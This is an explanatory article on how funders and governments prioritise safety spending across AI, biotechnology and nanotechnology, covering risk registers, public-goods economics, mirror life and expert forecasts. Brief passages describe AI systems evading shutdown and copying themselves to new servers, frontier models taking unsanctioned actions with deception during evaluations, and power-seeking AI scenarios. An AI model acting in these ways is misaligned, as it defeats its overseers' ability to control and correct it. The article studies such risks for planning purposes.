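# How safety priorities are set across several emerging technologies at once

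## What it means to set safety priorities across technologies

Setting safety priorities across technologies means dividing a limited budget among several technologies, each of which might one day cause a global catastrophe. For example, a foundation might have $100 million a year for reducing large-scale risks, and its staff might believe that advanced AI, engineered viruses and future forms of nanotechnology could all do enormous harm. They could spend everything on whichever looks worst, split the money, or buy things that would help in almost any disaster, such as food reserves and backup communications. A government ministry faces the same choice with more money and more constraints. None of these technologies has caused a global catastrophe yet, so neither the foundation nor the ministry can work out the odds from past cases.

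The question is fairly new. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay on the dangers of several new technologies. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) treated existential risk as a separate category in *Existential Risks*. By 2022, the US Congress had written a version of that category into law.

### The terms

An emerging technology is one whose development or main uses still lie largely ahead, so past experience is a poor guide to its harms. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) reviewed the literature on innovation and settled on five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. The label is a matter of degree, and AI still qualifies even though millions of people use it at work, because developers have yet to build the systems that most worry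 catastrophe planners. Biologists can order synthetic DNA from a supplier, but nobody has started a pandemic with a pathogen designed in a laboratory. Manufacturers already put engineered nanoparticles into sunscreens and coatings, but atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that would build large objects with every atom placed by design, remains a proposal.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human life or well-being on a global scale. An existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person), and called a risk existential only if it was both global and beyond recovery. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it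 would be existential only if civilisation never regained its prospects. An AI-run attack that cut off power across several continents would also be a global catastrophe, while a permanent seizure of control by AI systems would be an existential one. With nanotechnology, a global catastrophe might be a war fought with cheap, mass-produced new weapons, and an existential one might be the destruction of the biosphere by machines that copy themselves.

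The definition of existential risk affects how officials classify threats. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* limits the term to the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. If AI systems took power permanently but left everyone alive, that would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. An American official working from the statute could count it only as a global catastrophic risk, the law's term for events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

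Three more terms describe how the harm might come about. Misuse is harm caused by people who deliberately use a technology for destructive purposes. Loss of control is harm from a technology that acts, spreads or copies itself in ways its makers can no longer stop. A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses.

| | AI | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Criminals automate attacks on hospital computers | A terrorist group builds and releases a virus | An attacker releases self-copying machines that feed on organic matter |
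| Loss of control | A system evades shutdown and copies itself to new servers | A modified virus escapes a laboratory and spreads | Self-copying machines built for a sealed plant get out and keep multiplying |
| Dual-use | A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and intruders | DNA synthesis yields vaccines and pathogens | Atomically precise manufacturing yields cheap goods and cheap weapons |

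Real cases tend to fit more than one row. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) describes how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice around 2001, modified mousepox, a disease that mice normally survive. They accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even in mice immune to the original virus. The work had a beneficial purpose, but Bostrom points out that the findings soon appeared in the open literature, where someone with worse intentions could read them.

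For AI, researchers use "loss of control" in a stricter sense. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario would require systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. Later that year, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to incidents in which frontier models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during evaluations, in some cases with human-like deception. Those incidents fall well short of loss of control in this sense, though they involve some of its elements.

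### Shared work and technology-specific work

A funder who thinks several of these hazards matter can fund two broad kinds of protection. The first, shared safety work, is research or measures meant to reduce risk from several technologies at once. The second, a technology-specific agenda, is a research programme aimed at the hazards of one technology.

A national risk register is an example of the shared sort. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the country's most serious risks. It covers 95 risks and scenarios, from floods to terrorist attacks. Officials assess each one using the same method, set out in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate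 its likelihood over the next five years, or over two years for malicious acts because those threats change faster, and assign it to one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. They score its impact from 1 to 5, based on seven kinds of damage, including harm to human welfare, the economy and essential services. Experts from universities, industry and charities then challenge the results. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

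The common scale lets planners compare a pandemic with a power cut. The register also helps them prepare for consequences that many risks share. For example, a stockpile or an expert response team is useful whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory.

The national register has gaps, though, as a tool for comparing emerging technologies. Five years is a short horizon for a technology that may need decades, and a method that sets aside highly unlikely extremes will tend to exclude the outcomes that make a risk existential. The register also mostly omits AI, which the government treats as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term pressure with no single moment of emergency. The government assesses 26 such risks, including AI and the expansion of engineering biology, in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It uses scenarios about the future there because it found probabilistic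 assessment less effective for slow, systemic problems. The national register also leaves out AI loss-of-control scenarios, which alarm some researchers most. In reply to a parliamentary question in February 2026 about adding them, the Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that a third document, the science ministry's own AI risk register, already included them.

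Safety agendas differ widely between technologies. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. This is difficult partly because a system can perform perfectly in training and still have learned the wrong goal. In one experiment Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a simple game where the coin always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers could not have detected this error from the agent's earlier scores. Alignment researchers try to catch or prevent such failures, for instance by examining a model's internal components or by using some AI systems to oversee others.

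Screening of DNA orders addresses a hazard that has no counterpart in that work. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, its staff check who the customer is and whether the purpose is legitimate before shipping. Nanoparticle toxicology has even less in common with that work. Toxicologists expose cells or laboratory animals to particles of a given size, shape and coating, and measure the damage and how long the particles stay in the body. Their results protect factory workers and consumers. A planner would learn almost nothing from them about self-copying machines, which is a reason to ask what a "nanotechnology safety" budget pays for.

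Safety priorities for a single field partly overlap with those shared across several. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets an agenda for AI alone. Yet it includes screening of commercial DNA synthesis orders, because a model that helps a novice design a pathogen does less harm if no supplier will make the DNA. The 2026 edition also promoted societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop, to one of its four main areas. Shared priorities also influence work in specific fields. The ministerial foreword to the UK government's progress report on its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) cites the frequent appearance of biological risks at the top of the national risk register as a reason to take them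 so seriously.

### Why markets and governments underfund both

In the standard economic explanation, protection of this kind is scarce because reducing the risk of a global catastrophe is a global public good. Everyone benefits, including those who paid nothing, so whoever pays gets only a fraction of the value. Markets and national governments both undersupply such goods.

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that argued for addressing these risks as one class, gave a rough estimate of the expected loss from them. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3% (each year's delay makes a dollar count for 3% less), all future output is worth 70 ÷ 0.03, or somewhat over $2,000 trillion today. The brief assumed a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe over the century, or 0.1% a year,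 and a loss of one tenth of that value, $200 trillion. The expected loss is 0.1% of $200 trillion, or $200 billion a year.

The 10% estimate came from participants at a 2008 conference on global risks, who were not a random sample. If the chance is 1%, the value of removing the risk entirely falls from $200 billion to $20 billion, and no programme on offer would remove it entirely. The exercise is more useful for showing what happens when one country considers paying.

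Take an invented programme that costs $10 billion a year and removes a quarter of the risk, so that on the brief's figures it is worth $50 billion to the world. A country with 3% of world output receives roughly 3% of the benefit, $1.5 billion, and will not pay $10 billion for it. In general, a government that counts only its own citizens' losses, and receives a share *s* of the benefit *B*, will pay the cost *C* alone only if

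*sB* > *C*, that is, if *B*/*C* > 1/*s*.

A country with 3% of world output would fund the programme only if it were worth more than 33 times its cost. A country with a quarter of world output would fund anything worth more than four times its cost, including this programme, but would still pass over projects worth two or three times their cost. In this sense, as Beckstead and Ord put it, even a large country acting in its citizens' interests may underinvest. All countries would gain if each contributed in proportion to its output, but each would gain a little more by letting the others pay. For some threats, paying is not enough, because one country that refuses to comply can undo the precautions of the rest.

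Lack of precedent makes agreement harder. Politicians and voters usually attend to a risk after it has caused damage somewhere, and learn from that damage. Bostrom argues that trial and error is useless against existential risks because there is no second attempt. Investors can bet on events that have never happened, so in an ordinary market a few well-informed people are enough to put a price on them. A public good has no such market, and the Future of Humanity Institute concluded that governments would have to agree on the value of the risk before they could share its cost. People can still learn some lessons from small failures, as they did from the mousepox accident. But ignorance is only part of the problem. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they blame developers' weak incentives to use them.

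Regulation is also politically difficult because its burdens fall on a few companies and agencies, which notice them and lobby against it, while its benefits are spread across billions of people. Those benefits are invisible when regulation works, because the event it prevents does not occur.

Safety priorities also affect people not yet born, who cannot vote. The Future of Humanity Institute quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that, if the population stayed level for ten million years, some 500 trillion people would be yet to come. How much they should count is disputed, and Bostrom notes that the answer depends heavily on discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss a century away counts for about 5% as much as the same loss today, and a loss ten thousand years away counts for practically nothing. Elections every four or five years are a problem whatever one thinks about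 the far future, because a government that pays for protection today will probably have left office before anyone could notice the difference.

These arguments are stronger for some technologies than for others. Measures against an engineered pandemic also work against ordinary epidemics, and Bostrom thought more spending on them would probably be cost-effective even ignoring the risk of extinction. In AI, doubts about reliability and security are holding back sales, so companies have a commercial reason to make their agents dependable. They have much less reason to pay for protection against harms to third parties. The public-goods argument therefore implies a shortfall but not its size, and the shortfall may not be largest for the most dangerous technology.

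### Who decides, and what they have to decide

Four kinds of organisation make these choices. Philanthropic funders have the most freedom to choose; Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, pays for work on both AI and biosecurity. Governments have far more money but divide the work among many offices. The 2022 American law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from more than a dozen other departments and agencies. They must report to Congress every ten years, a long interval for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* reports that the department has since published the first assessment. Research centres decide what their own staff will study, and their papers influence which problems funders take seriously. Companies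 decide how much of their own engineering effort goes into safety, and they also help set the wider agenda. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Huawei and OpenAI, for example, contributed to the Singapore document.

Setting safety priorities across technologies means deciding which technologies to include and estimating how likely and how severe the harm from each might be. Funders and governments also need to estimate what extra funding would achieve, because the worst risk is not always the best one to spend more on. They then have to choose between shared and technology-specific work, which depends partly on whether a safety method that succeeds in one field also works in another. They may also try to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. They have to decide how much of the total funding should go to AI, who will do the work,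 and who has the authority to set the priorities. And they need a way to revise their decisions when a forecast fails, as forecasts about nanotechnology did.

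## Choosing which technologies to consider

A foundation that wants to compare technologies first needs a list of them, and the way its staff draw up the list largely determines what they find. They can look for a property that makes a technology dangerous, ask experts for nominations, or start from the systems that keep people alive and ask what might break them.

### Looking for a dangerous property

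In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered microbe, or a robot that can build more robots, could keep multiplying after its makers lost track of it. Sixty doublings would turn a gram of self-copying material into more than a trillion tonnes. Ordinary organisms run out of food or meet predators long before that, so the argument is only as strong as the reasons to think a new replicator would escape these limits.

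Joy also worried that a small group or even one person could do enormous damage with the newer technologies, which he expected to require little more than knowledge. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are complex and expensive and need materials that are hard to obtain, which has kept them in the hands of governments. To reduce the danger, Joy proposed "relinquishment," in which scientists and governments would give up the most dangerous lines of research. Inspectors would check that countries complied, and scientists would take something like a Hippocratic oath.

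Most replies were about relinquishment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that there would be no bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. This is a strong objection to giving up genetics, but it applies much less to giving up a few experiments. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on human-level AI research would fail because the work is dual-use and easy to hide, so no country could verify that its rivals had stopped. He also expected little from an oath for scientists, because governments pressure them and they often cannot tell in advance which results will prove harmful.

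John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about the social side of technology, accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he had projected the technology forward without considering how society would respond. This criticism applies to his list of technologies as well as his remedy. Two technologies that share a physical property can still pose quite different risks if people can regulate only one of them.

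Self-copying is a good criterion for listing technologies that could get out of control. It covers engineered viruses and software that spreads from server to server, but not technologies that do harm without multiplying, such as a badly judged attempt to cool the climate. It also covers machines that nobody knows how to build. Eight years after Joy's essay, none of his three fields had advanced far enough to make his scenarios possible.

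### Asking experts for a list

The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief, written by seven experts, listed synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think and plan across all the domains that humans can. It took nuclear weapons as a precedent and argued that the new technologies might be harder to control because, unlike nuclear bombs, they would not require rare uranium or plutonium.

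Each technology was included for a different reason. Natural selection limits how destructive a pathogen can be, but synthetic biologists could combine high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period, which occur separately in nature. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by pumping sulphate particles into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. One country could do this alone, and might cause drought or damage the ozone layer. Distributed manufacturing, or making goods without central factories, would let people get around controls on weapons. People had already printed working guns at home, and the most extreme form of distributed manufacturing was atomically precise manufacturing in small household machines. AGI might give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else, or take destructive actions that its makers had not foreseen.

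These four technologies have less in common than Joy's three. Geoengineering does not replicate itself, and a terrorist cell could hardly carry it out on a scale that mattered. The reasons for grouping the four were mainly practical. Officials could assess them in similar ways, and sensible policies for one often resembled those for another.

Two of the seven, Toby Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later published lists of their own. *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists, includes both among many others. Ord's 2020 book covers asteroids, volcanoes, stellar explosions, nuclear weapons, climate change, environmental damage, pandemics, AI and global authoritarianism. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review adds the slow brightening of the Sun, physics experiments that go wrong, and unknown future technologies, with atomically precise manufacturing as an example. Both lists still include AI,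 and engineered pathogens fit under pandemics, but geoengineering and distributed manufacturing no longer have separate entries.

Most of the additions are weak evidence that the world changed between 2014 and 2020. Ord considered anything that could destroy humanity's future, including long-known risks such as asteroids, whereas the brief covered only new technologies. A planner should check that two lists were written to answer the same question before drawing conclusions from their differences.

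The compiler's mandate also affects which technologies a report considers. The World Academy of Art and Science found that some threats, including AI, recur across many published risk reports, but that insurers emphasise new liabilities and intelligence agencies emphasise security. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, which focuses on international governance, has five entries: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. Its AI chapter, *AI in military decision-making* (2025), is about armed forces building AI into command systems faster than governments can agree on rules, so it would not cover a civilian system that escaped control.

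| | Joy, 2000 | Oxford brief, 2014 | Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025 | Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Under robotics | AGI | AI | Military decision-making only |
| Biotechnology | Genetics | Synthetic biology | Under pandemics | No separate entry |
| Nanotechnology | Nanotechnology | Under distributed manufacturing | Under unknown future technologies | No separate entry |
| Geoengineering | No entry | Geoengineering | No separate entry | No separate entry |

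### Sorting catastrophes by what fails

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) proposed describing a catastrophe by the critical system it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it, rather than starting from technologies. A system is critical if disrupting it beyond some limit would seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Critical systems range from physical ones, such as the climate, through the cells and organs of the body, to ecosystems and social systems such as food supply and health care. Damage can spread by natural means such as wind and ocean currents, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through something that copies itself. Prevention can fail because of one person's mistake, a badly run institution, or weak rules above the level of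 individual institutions.

An engineered virus that leaked from a laboratory would attack the organs of the people it infected, and if enough of them fell ill, hospitals and food distribution would begin to fail too. It would spread because it copies itself and because passengers would carry it through airports. Avin and colleagues traced the failures that could lead to an accidental release. A technician may lack skill or misjudge the danger, the laboratory may have too few staff or the wrong incentives, and outside authorities may fail to monitor the laboratory or enforce the rules.

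Suppose instead that terrorists had released the same virus. The damage and spread would hardly change, but the failures behind the outbreak would, and they might include a DNA supplier's failure to check its customer. If the virus had come from a farm animal, the failure might have been too little spending on veterinary surveillance. Funding hospital capacity would therefore help in all three cases, while funding laboratory inspections would help mainly in one.

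The scheme also shows connections that are hard to see in a list of technologies. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war are unrelated events, but each could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Ways of producing food without sunlight therefore deserve more attention than a planner considering only one of these threats would give them. Avin and colleagues point out that addressing several threats does not by itself make such work a higher priority, because probability, cost and effectiveness also matter.

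They first tested the scheme on eight familiar scenarios that experts considered plausible. The only one about AI involves its use as a weapon. Their tables leave out failures of prevention, because including them would split each scenario into many narrower ones. They hoped researchers would look for unknown threats by exploring unfamiliar combinations of system and spread, though they accepted that even an exhaustive search could miss some.

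Such schemes are part of a broader change in the study of global risk. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) report that people often ask researchers what they should worry about most. Beard and Hobson compare this question to the story of Noah, who survived because he knew exactly which disaster was coming. Several contributors to their book prefer to study what makes societies vulnerable. A funder choosing between AI and biology still has to use that knowledge to decide which fields get grants.

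### Scanning the horizon

A horizon scan is a structured search for problems that most people have not yet noticed. Conservation biologists have run one every year for well over a decade, using a version of the Delphi method. Experts score items separately, learn what the others think and then reconsider. In *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2024*, a panel of 31 ranked its own suggestions by novelty and likely impact before discussing the top 37.

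Dal Prá and colleagues carried out a similar exercise on global catastrophic risk in 2024. One of the 32 participating scientists describes it in *What could go wrong?* The scientists submitted 96 global issues that they thought were being overlooked, then narrowed these down to the 15 that a majority considered most important.

About half of the 15 issues involve technology, and several combine two fields that are usually listed separately. One is the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems, and another is an arms race in bioengineering that AI makes easier to join. Others include autonomous weapons, surveillance states, and satellite collisions that could make low orbits unusable. Geoengineering reappears more specifically as termination shock. If a country had been cooling the planet with reflective particles and a war stopped the spraying, temperatures could quickly rise by several degrees.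 The remaining issues include heat stress, failing food systems, and governments too weak to respond to a crisis.

A scan's results depend heavily on who takes part and what the organisers ask. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and technologists and looked ahead twelve months and five years. They named gaps in governance as the main source of risk, which is more useful to a diplomat than to a funder choosing between technologies. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) used a Delphi survey to assess 40 risks. Participants judged three to be potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters, and "loss of power by humans". The last describes an outcome without specifying which technology might cause it.

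Panel members can submit only what they know about, and an item that only one specialist understands is less likely to win a majority vote. In December 2024, biologists published a warning about a hazard that was not among Dal Prá's 15.

### Mirror life, a late addition

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be an organism, most plausibly a bacterium, built from the opposite forms.

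The warning about mirror organisms appeared in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists were behind it. They included immunologists, ecologists, biosecurity experts and leading synthetic biologists. Several had considered creating a mirror organism a long-term goal of their own, but changed their minds when they worked through the consequences.

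The danger they described comes from the shape of a mirror bacterium's molecules. The viruses that kill bacteria, the predators that eat them, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise it, and most existing antibiotics would probably do little. The bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients, but it might face hardly any of the enemies that keep other bacteria in check. Joy's argument lacked a specific reason like this to think that a replicator would escape the usual limits.

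The danger of mirror bacteria remains an extrapolation, since nobody can observe how one would behave without making it. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British science advisers have noted that the mismatch between mirror and ordinary molecules might also hinder the bacterium from infecting ordinary cells. The case for caution therefore depends partly on how little anyone would lose by not making one. Mirror molecules have medical uses, but a living mirror organism would offer almost no benefit beyond the achievement itself.

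The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They thought nobody would be able to make them for at least ten years. Specialists quickly agreed that the bacteria should not be made. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" the idea is a very bad one (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

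Official action followed in 2026. In March the UN Secretary-General's science advisers called the risks of mirror life extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium. The Straits Times commentary *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by co-hosts of a Singapore meeting on the subject that September, describes both steps.

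In July, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. A footnote to the definition names the creation of mirror organisms. Earlier American rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, but Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. This change matters as much as the footnote, because an organism that nobody has made was unlikely to appear on the old list.

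Protection is still incomplete, and there is no binding global ban. The US restriction covers only federal funding, though institutions that receive it must also report dangerous work funded by others. It generally doesn't cover purely computational design. The ten-year estimate may also be too long. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living components. The cell copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations. It was neither a mirror cell nor truly alive, but building a mirror bacterium would require similar skills.

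Scientists also disagree about when restrictions should begin on the path to a mirror cell. Etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one. Banning work too early would stop research on such drugs, but waiting too long might leave only a short step to the organism. The organisers of the Singapore meeting suggested increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a cell that can reproduce.

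### How lists go wrong

Mirror life shows that a broad heading can hide an omission. The 2014 brief's "synthetic biology" nominally covers mirror bacteria, but the danger it described was an engineered disease, possibly used by terrorists. Its suggested investments included general-purpose vaccines and antibiotics. A funder who had paid for all of them would have gained little protection against a mirror bacterium released by accident. One safeguard is to reserve some money for technologies nobody has listed, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh keeps an entry for unknown ones. The brief's suggestion to pay scientists and engineers to report on risks from their own fields also fits this case well.

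Arbitrarily splitting or merging entries can also change their ranking, even when the underlying risks stay the same. Suppose assessors give natural pandemics, engineered viruses and mirror bacteria each a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and geoengineering a 3% chance. Geoengineering ranks first if all four are listed separately. But if someone merges the three biological entries, and the risks are independent, biology ranks first with a chance of 1 − 0.98³, or nearly 6%.

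Compilers of risk lists make very different choices about how to categorize technologies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides AI into 24 domains of risk. A 2023 report for the UN's disaster-reduction office started from 302 hazards and selected ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It left AI off the ten and treated it as a force that affects many hazards. Both choices are defensible, but comparing the number of entries on the two lists would not show how dangerous AI is. The breadth of the category also affects where AI ranks. A reasonable rule is to split a category when its parts need different protective work, as ordinary pathogens and mirror bacteria do.

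Items can also stay on a list because they have always been there. In 2023, Rumtin Sepasspour reviewed 31 books and seven reports to find the global catastrophic risks they mentioned most often. Counting mentions is a fair way to summarise a field but a poor way to choose priorities, because every new list that copies the old ones adds to the count. A hazard first described last year would score close to zero. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN's digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for 69% of explicit mentions of existential risk, while AI and synthetic biology received little or no attention. That share is not evidence of how much attention nuclear war deserves, though it may well deserve a great deal.

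Researchers' interests can also keep a technology on the list. Beard and Hobson say that the study of existential risk still has an "arguably disproportionately" strong focus on technologies that many of its researchers want to see developed, such as AI and biotechnology. Knowing a technology well helps researchers find its hazards, as it helped the biologists who warned about mirror life, but it gives them less reason to look at other technologies.

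A foundation can drop a technology from its list at its next board meeting, and many list-makers have quietly dropped nanotechnology. A list written into law is harder to change. An American law of 2022 set out a list of hazards, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed six hazards under that law for the Department of Homeland Security.

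## Estimating and comparing the risks

Once a foundation has listed the risks, its staff have to work out which are worst, but published estimates differ widely. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared several estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity or its prospects over roughly the next century. They ranged from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000. Depending on which estimate they believe, people might ignore the problem or work on little else.

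### What survival so far can show

For natural hazards, history supplies at least a ceiling. Beckstead and Ord start from the fact that humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Suppose nature had a fixed chance *p* of wiping the species out in any one century. The chance of getting through a single century would be 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 2,000 in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. If *p* were 1 in 500, that comes to

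(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or just under 2%. Humanity may have been that lucky, but it is more reasonable to conclude that the risk is lower than 1 in 500. With a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 it would have been 13.5%, which is hardly surprising, so the argument can't tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in a million.

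A longer record gives a lower ceiling on the risk. *Homo erectus*, an ancestor of modern humans, lasted about 1.8 million years, or 18,000 centuries, and from this Beckstead and Ord derive a second ceiling of 1 in 5,000 per century. They put the chance of surviving that long at such a risk below 2%. The chance is actually about 2.7%, and the risk would have to be about 1 in 4,600 to bring it down to 2%, but the error makes no practical difference.

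Humanity's survival record may be a misleading guide to the risk, because only a surviving species can make this calculation, and it will find an unbroken record however dangerous the world has been. Other mammals help with this problem, because palaeontologists can study the fossils of species that died out as well as those that lasted. Beckstead and Ord give the median lifespan of a mammal species as 2.2 million years. At a constant extinction rate, that implies a risk of about 1 in 32,000 per century, well below both ceilings.

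This calculation does not carry over to new technologies, because the exponent is the number of centuries humanity has survived a danger, and for a new technology that number is close to zero. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 0.8 of a century. Even if they had a 50% chance per century of destroying humanity, the chance of having survived this long would be 0.5^0.8, or 57%. For mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, the exponent is zero, and (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 whatever *p* is. The argument also assumes that natural dangers have stayed the same. That is fair for asteroids but doubtful for natural pandemics, which can now spread through air travel.

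Humanity's long survival suggests that natural extinction risks are low, but Beckstead and Ord think the short history of man-made risks suggests those are higher. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His estimate was an impression, and a nuclear war in 1962 would not necessarily have ended humanity. The survival argument still gives planners a baseline. If natural extinction risks add up to less than 0.2% a century, a technology with even a 1% chance of causing extinction would outrank all of them combined. Estimates of whether any technology is that dangerous have mostly come from asking people for their judgments.

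### Asking people for their best guess

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers. Participants gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology a 25% chance of killing at least a million people, a 10% chance of killing at least a billion, and a 5% chance of causing extinction. For superintelligent AI, the figures were 10%, 5% and 5%. A funder who relied on this survey would have judged nanotechnology as likely as AI to cause extinction and at least twice as likely to cause the smaller disasters.

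AI researchers have given conflicting impressions of their own field. Beckstead and Ord describe a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, of whom only 29 replied. The median respondent gave an 8% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity. Beckstead and Ord add that these researchers' expertise is in building AI systems, which is a different skill from forecasting their effects on society. In 2009, about 20 leading researchers met to discuss similar questions and were generally sceptical that people would lose control of AI. The panel included none of the researchers or members of the public who were worried, and it gave no reasons for its scepticism.

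Another approach is to break a scenario into steps, estimate each one, and multiply. Hadshar reports an example by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He gave a 65% chance that it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems capable of planning and seeking power, and an 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to build and use them. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The product is

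0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135,

or about 14%, and further steps bring Carlsmith's chance of an existential catastrophe down to 5%. The advantage of this method is that a critic can see which step to attack. Its weakness is that modest disagreements multiply. A sceptic who halved each of the four numbers would get less than 1%.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave his best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120: 10% from AI, about 3.3% from engineered pathogens, 0.1% from nuclear war, and about 17% from all causes. These are the judgements of one well-informed person, and many later writers have used them as a reference point.

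The most ambitious attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were experts on the risks, and the other half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for forecasting well and for persuading others. In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

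Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward the people who made them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because forecasters learn so slowly whether they were right. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. This works if informed people tend towards the truth, but it also rewards errors that everyone shares. Superforecasters scored better than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

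| Source | Respondents | Question | Chance given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Participants at one conference (median) | Human extinction by 2100 | AI 5%, nanotechnology weapons 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord himself | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | AI 10%, engineered pathogens 3.3%, nuclear war 0.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | AI 0.38%, nuclear war 0.074%, engineered pathogens 0.01% |
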